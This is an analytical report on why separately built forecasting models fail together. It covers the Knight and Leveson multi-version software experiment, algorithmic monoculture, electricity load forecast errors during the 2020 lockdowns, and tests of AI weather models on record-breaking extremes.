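*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing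 would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

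Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. These shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

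Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that diversity is useless. They used their data to examine systems in which three programs vote. Littlewood and colleagues report that these systems were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of them, however, were considerably worse than some single programs. An operator that combines several forecasts can likewise expect to gain on average, but it can't know how its own combination will do in the next storm.

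The COVID-19 Forecast Hub offers a test with actual forecasts. From 2020 it collected weekly predictions of the US epidemic from universities, companies and other groups using very different methods. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. Each forecast came with a range that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it less than half the time while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

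The teams' misses were concentrated in the weeks when the epidemic changed speed, as the account based on varying difficulty predicts. Overconfidence alone would have spread them over the whole period. Forecasts that combined several models did better than the others overall, but were also unreliable in those weeks.

Unlike the software experiment, this evaluation was not designed to test independence, and a low average does not show how many teams missed the same state in the same week. The evaluation also cannot separate the channels, because all the teams were forecasting the same epidemic from much the same case reports, and in 2020 none had a long record of earlier waves to learn from.

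### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm on ordinary days as well as during unusual events. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

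A firm hiring alone does better with the algorithm. But if two firms use it, the second to choose has to take the next candidate on a list whose errors have already affected the first firm's choice. A separate ranking would add new information, which may be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

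The loss from sharing a ranking algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates it is about 4%, and in another with three firms the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own rankings, everyone does best by using it.

The mechanism depends on two firms being unable to hire the same person. Demand forecasts have no such conflict, because PJM can forecast its own demand without taking anything from its neighbours. The closest parallel is in how operators use their forecasts. If two operators use the same model to decide which neighbour will have power to spare, both may plan to buy the same 1,000 MW. The paper therefore gives a reason to look for such conflicts in normal times, but it is not evidence of how forecasts behave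 in a storm.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the dangers of monoculture have been overstated, partly because the alternative is less diverse than its supporters assume. Human recruiters share biases, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data, so their errors would be correlated anyway. They add that a firm can gain an advantage by finding candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks, which limits how bad a monoculture can get when firms are free to leave it.

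Their most useful argument is that a monoculture can contain a great deal of independent information, because a single shared algorithm can be built from many separate ones, for example by averaging their scores. In their hiring simulations, with 1,000 candidates and independent errors, firms hired the best people when they all used the average. They did almost as well when each used its own algorithm, and worst when they all used one ordinary algorithm. The amount of independent information that went into the decisions mattered most.

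Other parts of Hedden and Raghavan's defence do not carry over to power grids. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared mistake changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. The number of grid operators that run short is not fixed. If ten operators' forecasts are too low on the same morning, all ten may run short, with no one to buy from. Hedden and Raghavan say that their conclusions depend on the number of jobs being fixed and may not hold elsewhere. They also consider the analogy with crops, in which one disease destroys a whole harvest, too hasty to settle the matter, but it is the closest comparison for forecasts in extreme events.

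### Many models, one record

If separate models fail together because they learned from the same data, training more of them may not help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes when training more models does help. It considers k models that each give a yes-or-no answer, and the probability that all k are wrong about the same case.

Whether separately trained models make the same errors depends on where the errors come from. Some come from randomness in training, such as a neural network's random starting weights. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can produce models that err on different cases, and under suitable conditions the chance that all k models are wrong falls exponentially with k. Other errors come from the data. If the sample contains no example of some rare group, every model trained on it is likely to fail on that group.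 According to the paper, learning cannot in general make errors independent when the data lack the necessary information.

Suppose a certain kind of storm occurs on one day in 1,000, independently of other days. A record of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of containing no such storm (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If ten operators all train on a record without one, they will all be unprepared, however many models they use. To bring the chance below 1%, they would need a record of about 4,600 days, or more than twelve years. With ten independent records of 1,000 days, the chance that all ten lack the storm is about 1 in 22,000. But neighbouring operators do not have independent records, because they experienced the same winters.

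Cohen and colleagues suggest splitting a fixed amount of data and training a separate model on each part. Each model is a little weaker, but the two are less likely to be wrong together. An operator with only one severe freeze in its record has reason to hesitate, because one of its two models would have no freeze in its training data. The formal results assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so they cover rare events but not a lockdown or a temperature outside that distribution. The paper leaves forecasts of quantities such as demand to future work.

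### When a shared model is the safer choice

Ten operators that share a model may still be safer than ten that each build their own, if the shared model is accurate enough. In the worst case, its errors are identical everywhere, and the total error has a standard deviation of n times σ′, where σ′ is the standard deviation for one operator. From the formula for the variance of the total, sharing reduces the total error if

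σ′ < σ√{[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n}.

For the ten operators above, with separate models whose errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW, the shared model has to get below:

- 95 MW if the separate errors are independent
- 222 MW if their correlation is 0.5
- 272 MW if their correlation is 0.8.

Separate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 already tend to fail together, so replacing them with a shared model loses little diversity, and an improvement of about 9% is enough to make up for it. In practice the required improvement is even smaller, because local surprises keep a shared model's errors from being identical across operators.

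The figures for extreme days matter most and are the hardest to estimate. A shared model that is 20% more accurate over a normal year could be worse in a freeze. But fitting it to all ten operators' records, including those of the one operator that has been through a freeze, would reduce the error the ten have in common, which averaging their separate models cannot do.

Keeping forecasters apart would also prevent operators from learning from each other's experience of storms. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using diverse software in its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements, which every version would inherit.

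Operators that share a model all make the same mistake when it is wrong, and a faulty update would reach all ten at once. An inexpensive precaution is to run a second, different model and watch for disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe this approach in the Airbus A310, where two programs ran side by side to control the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Since a grid operator cannot disconnect its forecast, it can instead call in more reserves when the models disagree.

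This check would have worked in the earlier storm example, because the straight-line and tree forecasts differed by 6,000 MW at 5°F. It would not have raised an alarm in a lockdown, because both models would have forecast normal Tuesday demand.

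## Electricity load forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns: operators' records and later tests

In spring 2020, lockdowns reduced electricity demand in many countries within a few weeks of one another. Operators publish both their day-ahead forecasts and the actual demand, so their errors are on record. Researchers have since tested many other models on the same months.

### The operators' own errors

*Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes the broadest comparison, calculating the average size of the hourly day-ahead forecast error in each of the seven US wholesale electricity markets. The table gives these errors as percentages for April, May and the first half of July in both years.

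| Market | April 2019 | April 2020 | May 2019 | May 2020 | 1–15 July 2019 | 1–15 July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Midcontinent (MISO) | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| New England | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| New York | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| PJM | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
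| Texas (ERCOT) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

In April and May, six of the seven markets had larger errors than a year earlier, but most of the increases were small. The average across the markets was 3.1% in both months, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% in 2019, and by July it was below the previous year's level. The largest increases were in MISO, where the error more than doubled in April, and in California, where it more than doubled in May. New York's errors were smaller than in 2019 in every month from March to July. (A single earlier year is a weak baseline.)

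Demand fell by much more than these errors. Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, compared each day's peak with the prediction of a model fitted to earlier data. April peaks were on average 8.1% lower than predicted. The drop was smallest in Texas (3.4%) and just over 10% in MISO and New York. An operator that ignored the lockdown would have overestimated those peaks by at least as much. The operators' errors averaged only 3.1% over all hours, so their use of recent demand and manual adjustments probably corrected for much of the drop.

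These averages do not show the direction of the errors. Invenia's *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020) compares hourly errors on weekdays in late March and April with those of the three previous years. In MISO, PJM and New York, the forecasts were all much too high at 6 a.m., because they included the usual climb towards a mid-morning peak even though much of the population was at home. SPP, which runs the grid on the Great Plains, seemed less affected until the week of 20 April, about a month after the others, when its forecasts became too high at all hours.

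Other records fit the table less well. Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply*, used federal data to examine the four weeks after each state's stay-at-home order. Forecast errors in New York and Florida were larger than in either the same weeks of 2019 or January 2020. New York's forecasts had recovered by May, but Florida's had not. They abandoned the comparison for California because its 2019 errors were unusually large, whereas Ruan and colleagues show smaller errors there in 2019 than in 2020. The two papers measure errors differently, but that does not obviously explain why their results for New York in April differ.

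Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, give a German forecast error of +3.51% in April 2019 and −2.49% in April 2020. They describe the 2020 errors as significantly larger, but by these figures the German error shrank, and the forecasts went from too low to too high. According to *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023), German forecasts from 2016 to 2019 were generally too low in the morning and evening hours, with errors averaging 1.56% of mean load.

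Chen and colleagues also report that California's overestimate grew from 1.28% to 5.39%. The 5.39% cannot be the average for the whole month if the table's 3.9% is correct, because an average in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other cannot exceed the average size of the errors. They plotted randomly selected days, which may account for the difference.

New York is the hardest case to explain, since it had one of the largest drops in demand and some of the smallest errors. The drop also varied by area. In the week of 30 March, NYISO (2020), the state's grid operator, found that 8 p.m. demand was 1.8% lower than expected in one area and 9.4% lower in another. In slides from later that year, *Forecasting and operation challenges under coronavirus conditions*, Alonge and Edelson (2020) plotted the errors of NYISO's production model beside those of a separate COVID model. The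 separate model may have helped, though the slides show 30-minute forecasts, not day-ahead ones.

### Different models on the same data

If the choice of method had mattered most, some types of model should have forecast well during the lockdown. Three studies each tested more than one type on the same data. Obst and colleagues compared an additive model, which sums separate effects for temperature, time of year and recent demand, with an ARIMA model, which uses only past demand. Wang and Wang's *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) tested three neural networks on data from New York State, two of which (LSTM and GRU) carry information from one time step to the next. The toolbox paper by Ruan and colleagues tested a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine on data from New York City.

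| Area and lockdown period | Model | Error before | Error in lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, first month | Additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% |
| | ARIMA | 4.10% | 5.44% |
| New York State, ten weeks | Plain neural network | 2.97% | 4.48% |
| | LSTM | 3.22% | 5.32% |
| | GRU | 2.78% | 4.85% |
| New York City, to 30 June | Neural network | 3.10% | 8.63% |
| | Random forest | 2.84% | 8.20% |
| | Support vector machine | 4.54% | 10.79% |

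In New York City, all three models' errors rose by 5.4 to 6.3 percentage points, and in the statewide test, all three rose by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Model design therefore made little difference within each test. The three statewide networks also had their worst days at the same time, in May, with errors above 10% between about the 40th and the 60th day after the stay-at-home order. Given that delay, the order alone may not have caused these errors. None of the studies reports how closely the models' errors matched hour by hour, which is needed to test the theory of joint failure.

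One exception comes from Portugal. Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting*, trained three kinds of network on national demand, without weather data. Their errors on 2019 were 2.00% for N-BEATS, a deep stack of simple layers, 2.09% for an LSTM and 2.24% for a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series. The researchers then added a year of training data and tested the same designs on 2020. Errors rose in spring and summer, but much less for the convolutional network, which had been the least accurate on 2019. Pelekis and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the old pattern less closely, so its accuracy fell less when the pattern changed. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their comparison covered only one country and one pandemic year.

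The research models generally did worse than the operators. NYISO's own day-ahead error in May 2020 was 2.0%. Chen and colleagues trained a standard neural network on 2018 and 2019 data as a proxy for operators' models, and its error for New York in the first half of May was 12.9%. Its error for France was 22.7%, while the French additive model, also without adaptation, had an error of 3.12% between mid-April and early June. Tests like this measure how a model performs if nobody intervenes. They overstate the errors in control rooms' forecasts, and they make a new method look better than it is when it is compared only with the proxy.

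### How a Kalman filter adapts

Obst and colleagues built a separate additive model for each half-hour of the day, fitted it to French data from 2012 to August 2019 and tried several ways of adapting it to the lockdown. The best single method was a Kalman filter, a procedure that revises a model's parameters after each observation. It keeps the shape of each effect, such as the curve relating demand to temperature, and changes only the weight on it:

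demand: yₜ = θₜ · f(xₜ) + εₜ

weights: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ.

Here f(xₜ) holds the effects for day t and θₜ their weights. The noise ε has variance σ², and Q is the variance of η, the amount by which the weights can drift from one day to the next. Each day the filter goes through four steps:

1. It forecasts demand with the current weights.
2. Once the actual demand is known, it calculates the forecast error.
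3. It moves the weights to remove part of that error. The part it removes is the gain, which is large when the weights are uncertain and small when demand is noisy.
4. It lowers its uncertainty about the weights, because it has seen one more day, and then adds Q, because the weights may have drifted.

When a single weight stands for the level of demand, the gain is P/(P + σ²), where P is the variance of the estimated level and σ² is the variance of the noise. In the earlier invented case, demand drops overnight from 50,000 to 42,000 MW, and the noise here has a standard deviation of 500 MW. A filter that allows no drift has a gain of about 0.1% after 1,000 days of data. If it allows the level to drift by about 112 MW a day, the gain settles at 20%. The third column of errors in the table is for the filter without drift, with P reset to nine times σ² on the first day, which makes the first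 gain 90%.

| Day after the drop | Forecast too high, no drift (MW) | Forecast too high, some drift (MW) | Forecast too high, no drift but reset (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 7,992 | 6,400 | 800 |
| 3 | 7,984 | 5,120 | 421 |
| 8 | 7,944 | 1,678 | 125 |

The figures leave out random noise and assume each day's demand is known before the next forecast. No setting helps on the first day. A permanently high gain would make the filter follow random fluctuations on ordinary days.

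The French results follow the same order. In the first month, the filter without drift had an error of 4.81%, almost the same as the unadapted model's 4.83%. Allowing drift reduced the error to 3.66%, and adding a reset at the start of the lockdown reduced it to 2.73%. More than half of the improvement came from drift, which did not require the lockdown's start date. From 16 April to 7 June, the error with drift and a reset was 1.62%, still somewhat above the normal level. All the French models used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so real day-ahead errors would have been larger.

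### Borrowing from Italy, Saturdays and phones

Since updating cannot help on the first day, Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, where lockdown began on 9 March, about a week before France's. They fitted a similar model to Italian demand for 2015–2019 and then fine-tuned it on the most recent weeks, starting from the old parameters and adjusting them in a limited number of small steps to improve the fit. They scaled the resulting parameter changes by the ratio of French to Italian demand and added them to the French parameters.

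Corrections borrowed from Italian data reduced the root mean square error of the French forecast from 3,005 to 1,984 MW on 16 and 17 March. The Kalman filter with a reset had an error of 2,674 MW on those days. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the transferred model's error was 6.09%, about twice that of the unadjusted model. Fine-tuning the transferred model further on French data reduced its error to 1.72%. An operator can use corrections from a neighbour for the first days of a lockdown only if the neighbour locked down earlier, so operators that all enter lockdown in the same week can't help each other this way.

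French working days had come to resemble Saturdays, so the researchers also tried the cruder method of running the old model as if every day were a Saturday. On its own, this was worse than leaving the model unchanged, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But adding it to a weighted average of the other forecasts lowered the average's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because the Saturday forecast was too low while the others were too high. This is a practical example of Littlewood and Miller's result that combining methods helps most when they fail differently. In New York State, Wang and Wang trained their networks only on pre-lockdown weekends, and errors fell to between 3.85% and 4.13%.

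Phone data measured the changes in people's activity more directly. Google and Apple published daily figures on visits to workplaces and shops, use of public transport and requests for driving directions. Chen and colleagues used these figures as inputs to neural networks for 12 areas in the United States and Europe, and tested the networks on the first half of May 2020. Nobody published mobility forecasts, so the networks used the current day's figures to forecast the next day's load.

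| Network | Training data | Average error over 12 areas |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018–2019 | 11.4% |
| Retrained | 15 February–30 April 2020 | 11.3% |
| With mobility | 15 February–30 April 2020 | 5.4% |
| With mobility, layers shared between areas | 15 February–30 April 2020 | 3.1% |

Retraining alone made the forecasts worse in seven of the 12 areas, probably because ten weeks of data, some of them from before the lockdowns, are very little for a network of this size. The retrained network and the first mobility network differ only in the phone data, so comparing them is the study's clearest test of what that data adds. The last version shares its first three layers between areas and learns the other two separately for each, so Seattle's forecast could draw on lockdown days in Boston and Chicago. The improvement over the operators' own forecasts is less certain. In California, the shared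 network's error was 3.15%, about half the operator's own error for May, but in New York it was 5.24%, far above NYISO's 2.0%.

Other tests of phone data had different results. In the toolbox paper by Ruan and colleagues, a simple correction based on the previous day's mobility reduced the New York City errors of the neural network, random forest and support vector machine to 5.25%, 6.15% and 6.84%, respectively. Updating the same models with new demand data had almost no effect, possibly because a few weeks of new observations had little weight compared with several years of old ones, as in the Kalman filter without drift.

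Wang and Wang found a much smaller benefit, part of which came from comparing every version with the original error of the LSTM, which was the highest of the three models at 5.32%. With mobility data, the plain network's error was 4.84% and the GRU's was 5.26%, up from 4.48% and 4.85% with ordinary training data. Adding case counts did more harm. It raised the GRU's error to 8.05%, and in New York City it also made the random forest less accurate.

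### Updating after every hour

A model can also learn continuously. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, tested this on 13 anonymous groups of buildings in central Melbourne, a city with some of the longest lockdowns in the world. They trained every model on the first three months of data, then compared fixed versions with online versions that adjusted their parameters slightly once after each new hour.

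FSNet is a continual-learning network designed to keep what it learned about normal weeks while it adapts to new ones. The table shows average errors for the building group that the paper reports in full. That group used an average of about 160 kWh an hour. The versions in the table had no mobility or temperature data.

| Method | Before the lockdowns (kWh) | First lockdown (kWh) | Between lockdowns (kWh) |
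|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, fixed | 21.4 | 192.5 | 235.3 |
| LSTM, fixed | 18.0 | 180.3 | 220.8 |
| N-BEATS, fixed | 11.7 | 87.4 | 107.0 |
| LSTM, online | 11.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| N-BEATS, online | 7.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 |
| FSNet | 5.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| Copy of last week's value | 45.3 | 57.2 | 38.3 |

For these buildings, every fixed model in the table was more accurate than copying last week's value before the lockdowns, but less accurate during the first lockdown. The models' errors were even larger between the lockdowns because electricity use had not returned to its old pattern. However, a grid operator would not run a model for two years without refitting it, and electricity use in a few buildings can change much more abruptly than in a whole region.

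FSNet was the most accurate method for 12 of the 13 groups. Mobility data improved the best forecast for only five groups. For nine groups, the best method had its largest errors before the lockdowns. Prabowo and colleagues attribute this to steadier electricity use while people stayed away. They measured errors in kWh, and such errors also tend to shrink when buildings use less power.

### Forecasting without knowing the outcome

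In most of these tests, the researchers already knew what the lockdown had done to demand. For example, an operator would have known when to apply the French reset because governments announced the lockdown dates, but not whether demand would change enough to justify it. A reset before a minor event makes the filter follow noise for several days, and the French study includes no such case. Even correct dates may not be enough. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) gave one model the actual lockdown dates. The model estimated that lockdowns lowered demand by 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, but in France another model still had the lowest average error.

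A competition run through IEEE DataPort, a data platform for engineers, avoided this problem. Entrants forecast hourly demand for an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW, on each of 30 days from 18 January 2021. They submitted each forecast 16 to 40 hours ahead and only then received the next day's data. De Vilmarest and Goude, two of the researchers from the French study, won. They applied their filters to four kinds of model (*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, 2021), with the following average errors in MW.

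| Period and adaptation | Past demand only | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2020, none | 27.0 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 20.6 |
| Competition, none | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Competition, filter with large drift | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Competition, filter that learns its own drift | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

All the figures include a correction based on the latest available errors, which is a mild form of adaptation. The model that used only past demand was the least accurate of the four before the pandemic and, without adaptation, the most accurate a year later, because it didn't rely on old relations between demand and the weather or calendar. Once the filters adapted the other three, they overtook it. The filter in the last row estimates from the data how fast the weights are changing, so it needs no reset date. A reset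 could even do lasting damage, since for filters without drift, a reset in March 2020 made three of the four models less accurate in the competition.

A weighted average of all the versions had an error of 10.9 MW, or about 1% of demand. De Vilmarest and Goude changed their procedure by hand during the month. On 8 February, for example, they relied on a single model because it had done best in the previous week. Their final score was 10.84 MW, and they calculate that it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept the first procedure. The difference is small, but it suggests that a week or two of results is a poor basis for choosing between models in an unstable period.

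The third-placed entry, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021), scored so close to the winner that the difference could have been due to chance. Ziel fitted each of his models to eight spans of recent data, from 28 to 1,123 days, so that some versions followed recent changes and others were fitted to several winters of data. His method then combined their forecasts, giving more weight to the versions that had been more accurate. He left out neural networks and boosted trees because they did poorly and did not improve the combination.

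By January 2021, every entrant had ten months of pandemic data. The competition therefore shows that models can adapt to a changed pattern without hindsight, but it does not test the first days of a sudden change, when operators most need help. Ziel's trial runs also missed those days, since he started them in June 2020, after the strongest effects of the shutdown had faded.

*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) proposes separate forecasts for the individual points where the grid delivers power, to help operators correct forecasts themselves. In a lockdown, an operator could raise the weekday forecast for residential areas and lower it for business districts, whereas a single correction for the whole region would be wrong for both. The paper uses the lockdown as an illustration and does not measure how much the method would have improved accuracy.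 The lockdown tests described here do not include the pretrained forecasting models that have since appeared.

### Too much power

Too much scheduled power is easier to deal with than too little. According to E&E News' *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*, MISO and PJM acknowledged larger forecast errors but had seen no effect on reliability. Alonge and Edelson write that New York's market rules let prices fall below zero, which gives generators a reason to produce less, and that the operator could also turn down wind and solar plants. The lockdowns are a weak test of the claim that forecast errors cause physical failures, because the forecasts were too high rather than too low and spare plants were plentiful.

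A surplus is still a problem when neighbouring grid operators all have one, because they can't easily sell it to each other. S&P Global reported that cuts to solar output in California rose from 1,260 MW in the first half of March 2020 to 3,834 MW in the second half. Sunnier days may explain some of that increase.

Another cost is redispatch, changing plants' output after the market has closed so that the grid stays within its limits. *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022) estimates that seven weeks of strict lockdown raised redispatch costs in one European market by 37%, or €129 million. The estimate does not separate the cost of low demand from the cost of forecasting it badly, and even with a perfect forecast the operator would have had to run the grid far below its usual load.

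## Experiments on weather and forecasting models that many operators share

The French lockdown tests used observed temperatures, but grid operators and nearly everyone else who plans for the next day have only forecasts. Temperature drives demand for heating and cooling, wind and cloud determine how much power wind and solar farms produce, and snow and ice slow delivery vehicles.

In the invented storm described earlier, demand rises by 550 MW for each degree the temperature falls below 20°F. If the weather forecast is 4°F too warm in that range, even a perfect load model underestimates demand by 2,200 MW. A wind turbine's output grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches its maximum, so below that maximum, a wind forecast that is 10% too high makes the power forecast about 33% too high. One faulty weather forecast can therefore lead an operator to expect too little demand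 and too much supply on the same day, and neighbouring operators may be using the same forecast.

Machine-learned weather models, usually called AI weather models, learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next, whereas physics-based models calculate the change from equations. The first AI model to enter routine operation was AIFS, in February 2025 (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*). AIFS belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based forecasts are the usual benchmark. By October 2026, other forecasting centres were starting to blend AI models into their products (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*).

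Energy firms are at least testing these models, though they may not use the results to trade or schedule plants. The paper by Garg and colleagues has four authors, three of whom work for a trading arm of the energy company RWE. An operator may also come to depend on an AI model without deciding to, if its weather vendor adopts one.

### Withheld storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, which takes relatively little computing power to train, and removed from its training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. Cyclones with lower central pressure are stronger, so this removed roughly those of Category 3 and above. They then tested the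 model on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

Removing the strong cyclones also removed a quarter of the data. To check that having less data was not the problem, the researchers trained another version on an equally small set that kept all the strong cyclones. They trained two more versions on data that each left out the strong cyclones from only one ocean. For each of the five training sets, they trained five models from different random starting weights.

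| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of the test storms |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| All, in a training set a quarter smaller | About the same |
| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None from the western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| None from the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 mph in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones reached 970 hPa, but about a day late. The models trained without such cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for the whole five days. When Sun and colleagues started these models from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the models forecast that it would weaken towards the range of intensities in that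 data.

The experiment isolates the effect of the historical record, one of the four ways separate operators can come to make the same error. With the same method and test storms, the error fell when the record contained comparable events. Training from new random starting weights did not help. Across five models trained without strong cyclones and 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm, no forecast reached the lowest pressure observed. If ten weather services each trained this model on the same period without strong cyclones, they would probably all miss the same storm.

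The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem.

The results for single oceans are more encouraging, since they suggest that a model can learn about a storm from similar ones elsewhere. The version trained without western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full model on three of the 13 test storms there. But similar pressure is not enough. Every version had learned from storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, and these did not help because different processes drive them. It is therefore unclear whether a model could learn about a Texas freeze from Siberian cold. Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of extreme, although they expect the limitation to apply to other AI weather models that learn in the same way.

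### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested finished models on records that real weather had broken. For each place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every case over land in 2020 that went beyond these limits, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (The number of separate events is far smaller, because one heat wave breaks records at thousands of neighbouring grid points.)

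One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES. Over the whole year, the AI models were generally more accurate, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. Data from 2018 gave the same ranking.

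The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat, too warm in record cold and too calm in record wind. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. In cold records, HRES's error stayed nearly constant as the margin grew.

Temperature forecasts that are too mild lead operators to underestimate electricity demand in both extreme heat and extreme cold, because air conditioners run more in the heat and electric heaters run more in the cold. This is one possible explanation for why operators' errors have the same sign, which the theory of coincident failures leaves open. A forecast of too little wind could offset part of the demand error, because wind farms would produce more than expected, unless the wind is so strong that turbines shut down.

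Because of the forecaster's dilemma described earlier, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and separately examined cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES performed better in both tests. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Carbon Brief quotes Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

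### Corrected forecasts and ensembles

Later results from 2026 weaken that conclusion considerably. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' test minimise squared error, which pulls forecasts towards the mean, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome. A forecast that looks too mild can still help people prepare for extreme heat. Suppose an AI model forecasts 36°C, and in the past one in five such forecasts preceded a record of 40°C. Someone who knows this can plan for a 20% chance of a record.

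Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how much of this information each model contains. They converted each forecast into a range of probabilities, based on what had followed similar forecasts from the same model, and scored the result. On monthly records in 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

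The correction was fitted and scored on the same year's outcomes, so the result shows the best the forecasts could achieve. In a separate check, the correction was fitted to 2018–2019 and applied to 2020. Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly kept their ranking for moderately extreme weather, but both lost more of their potential accuracy at more extreme thresholds. When the group applied the same score to the 2022 records in the study described earlier, HRES was still best at short lead times, which matter for a day-ahead forecast.

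If an operator fits its load model to a weather model's past forecasts, the load model can learn to correct part of the weather model's errors. If the operator's vendor then switches to an AI weather model and nobody refits the load model, the AI model's overly mild forecasts enter the demand forecast uncorrected.

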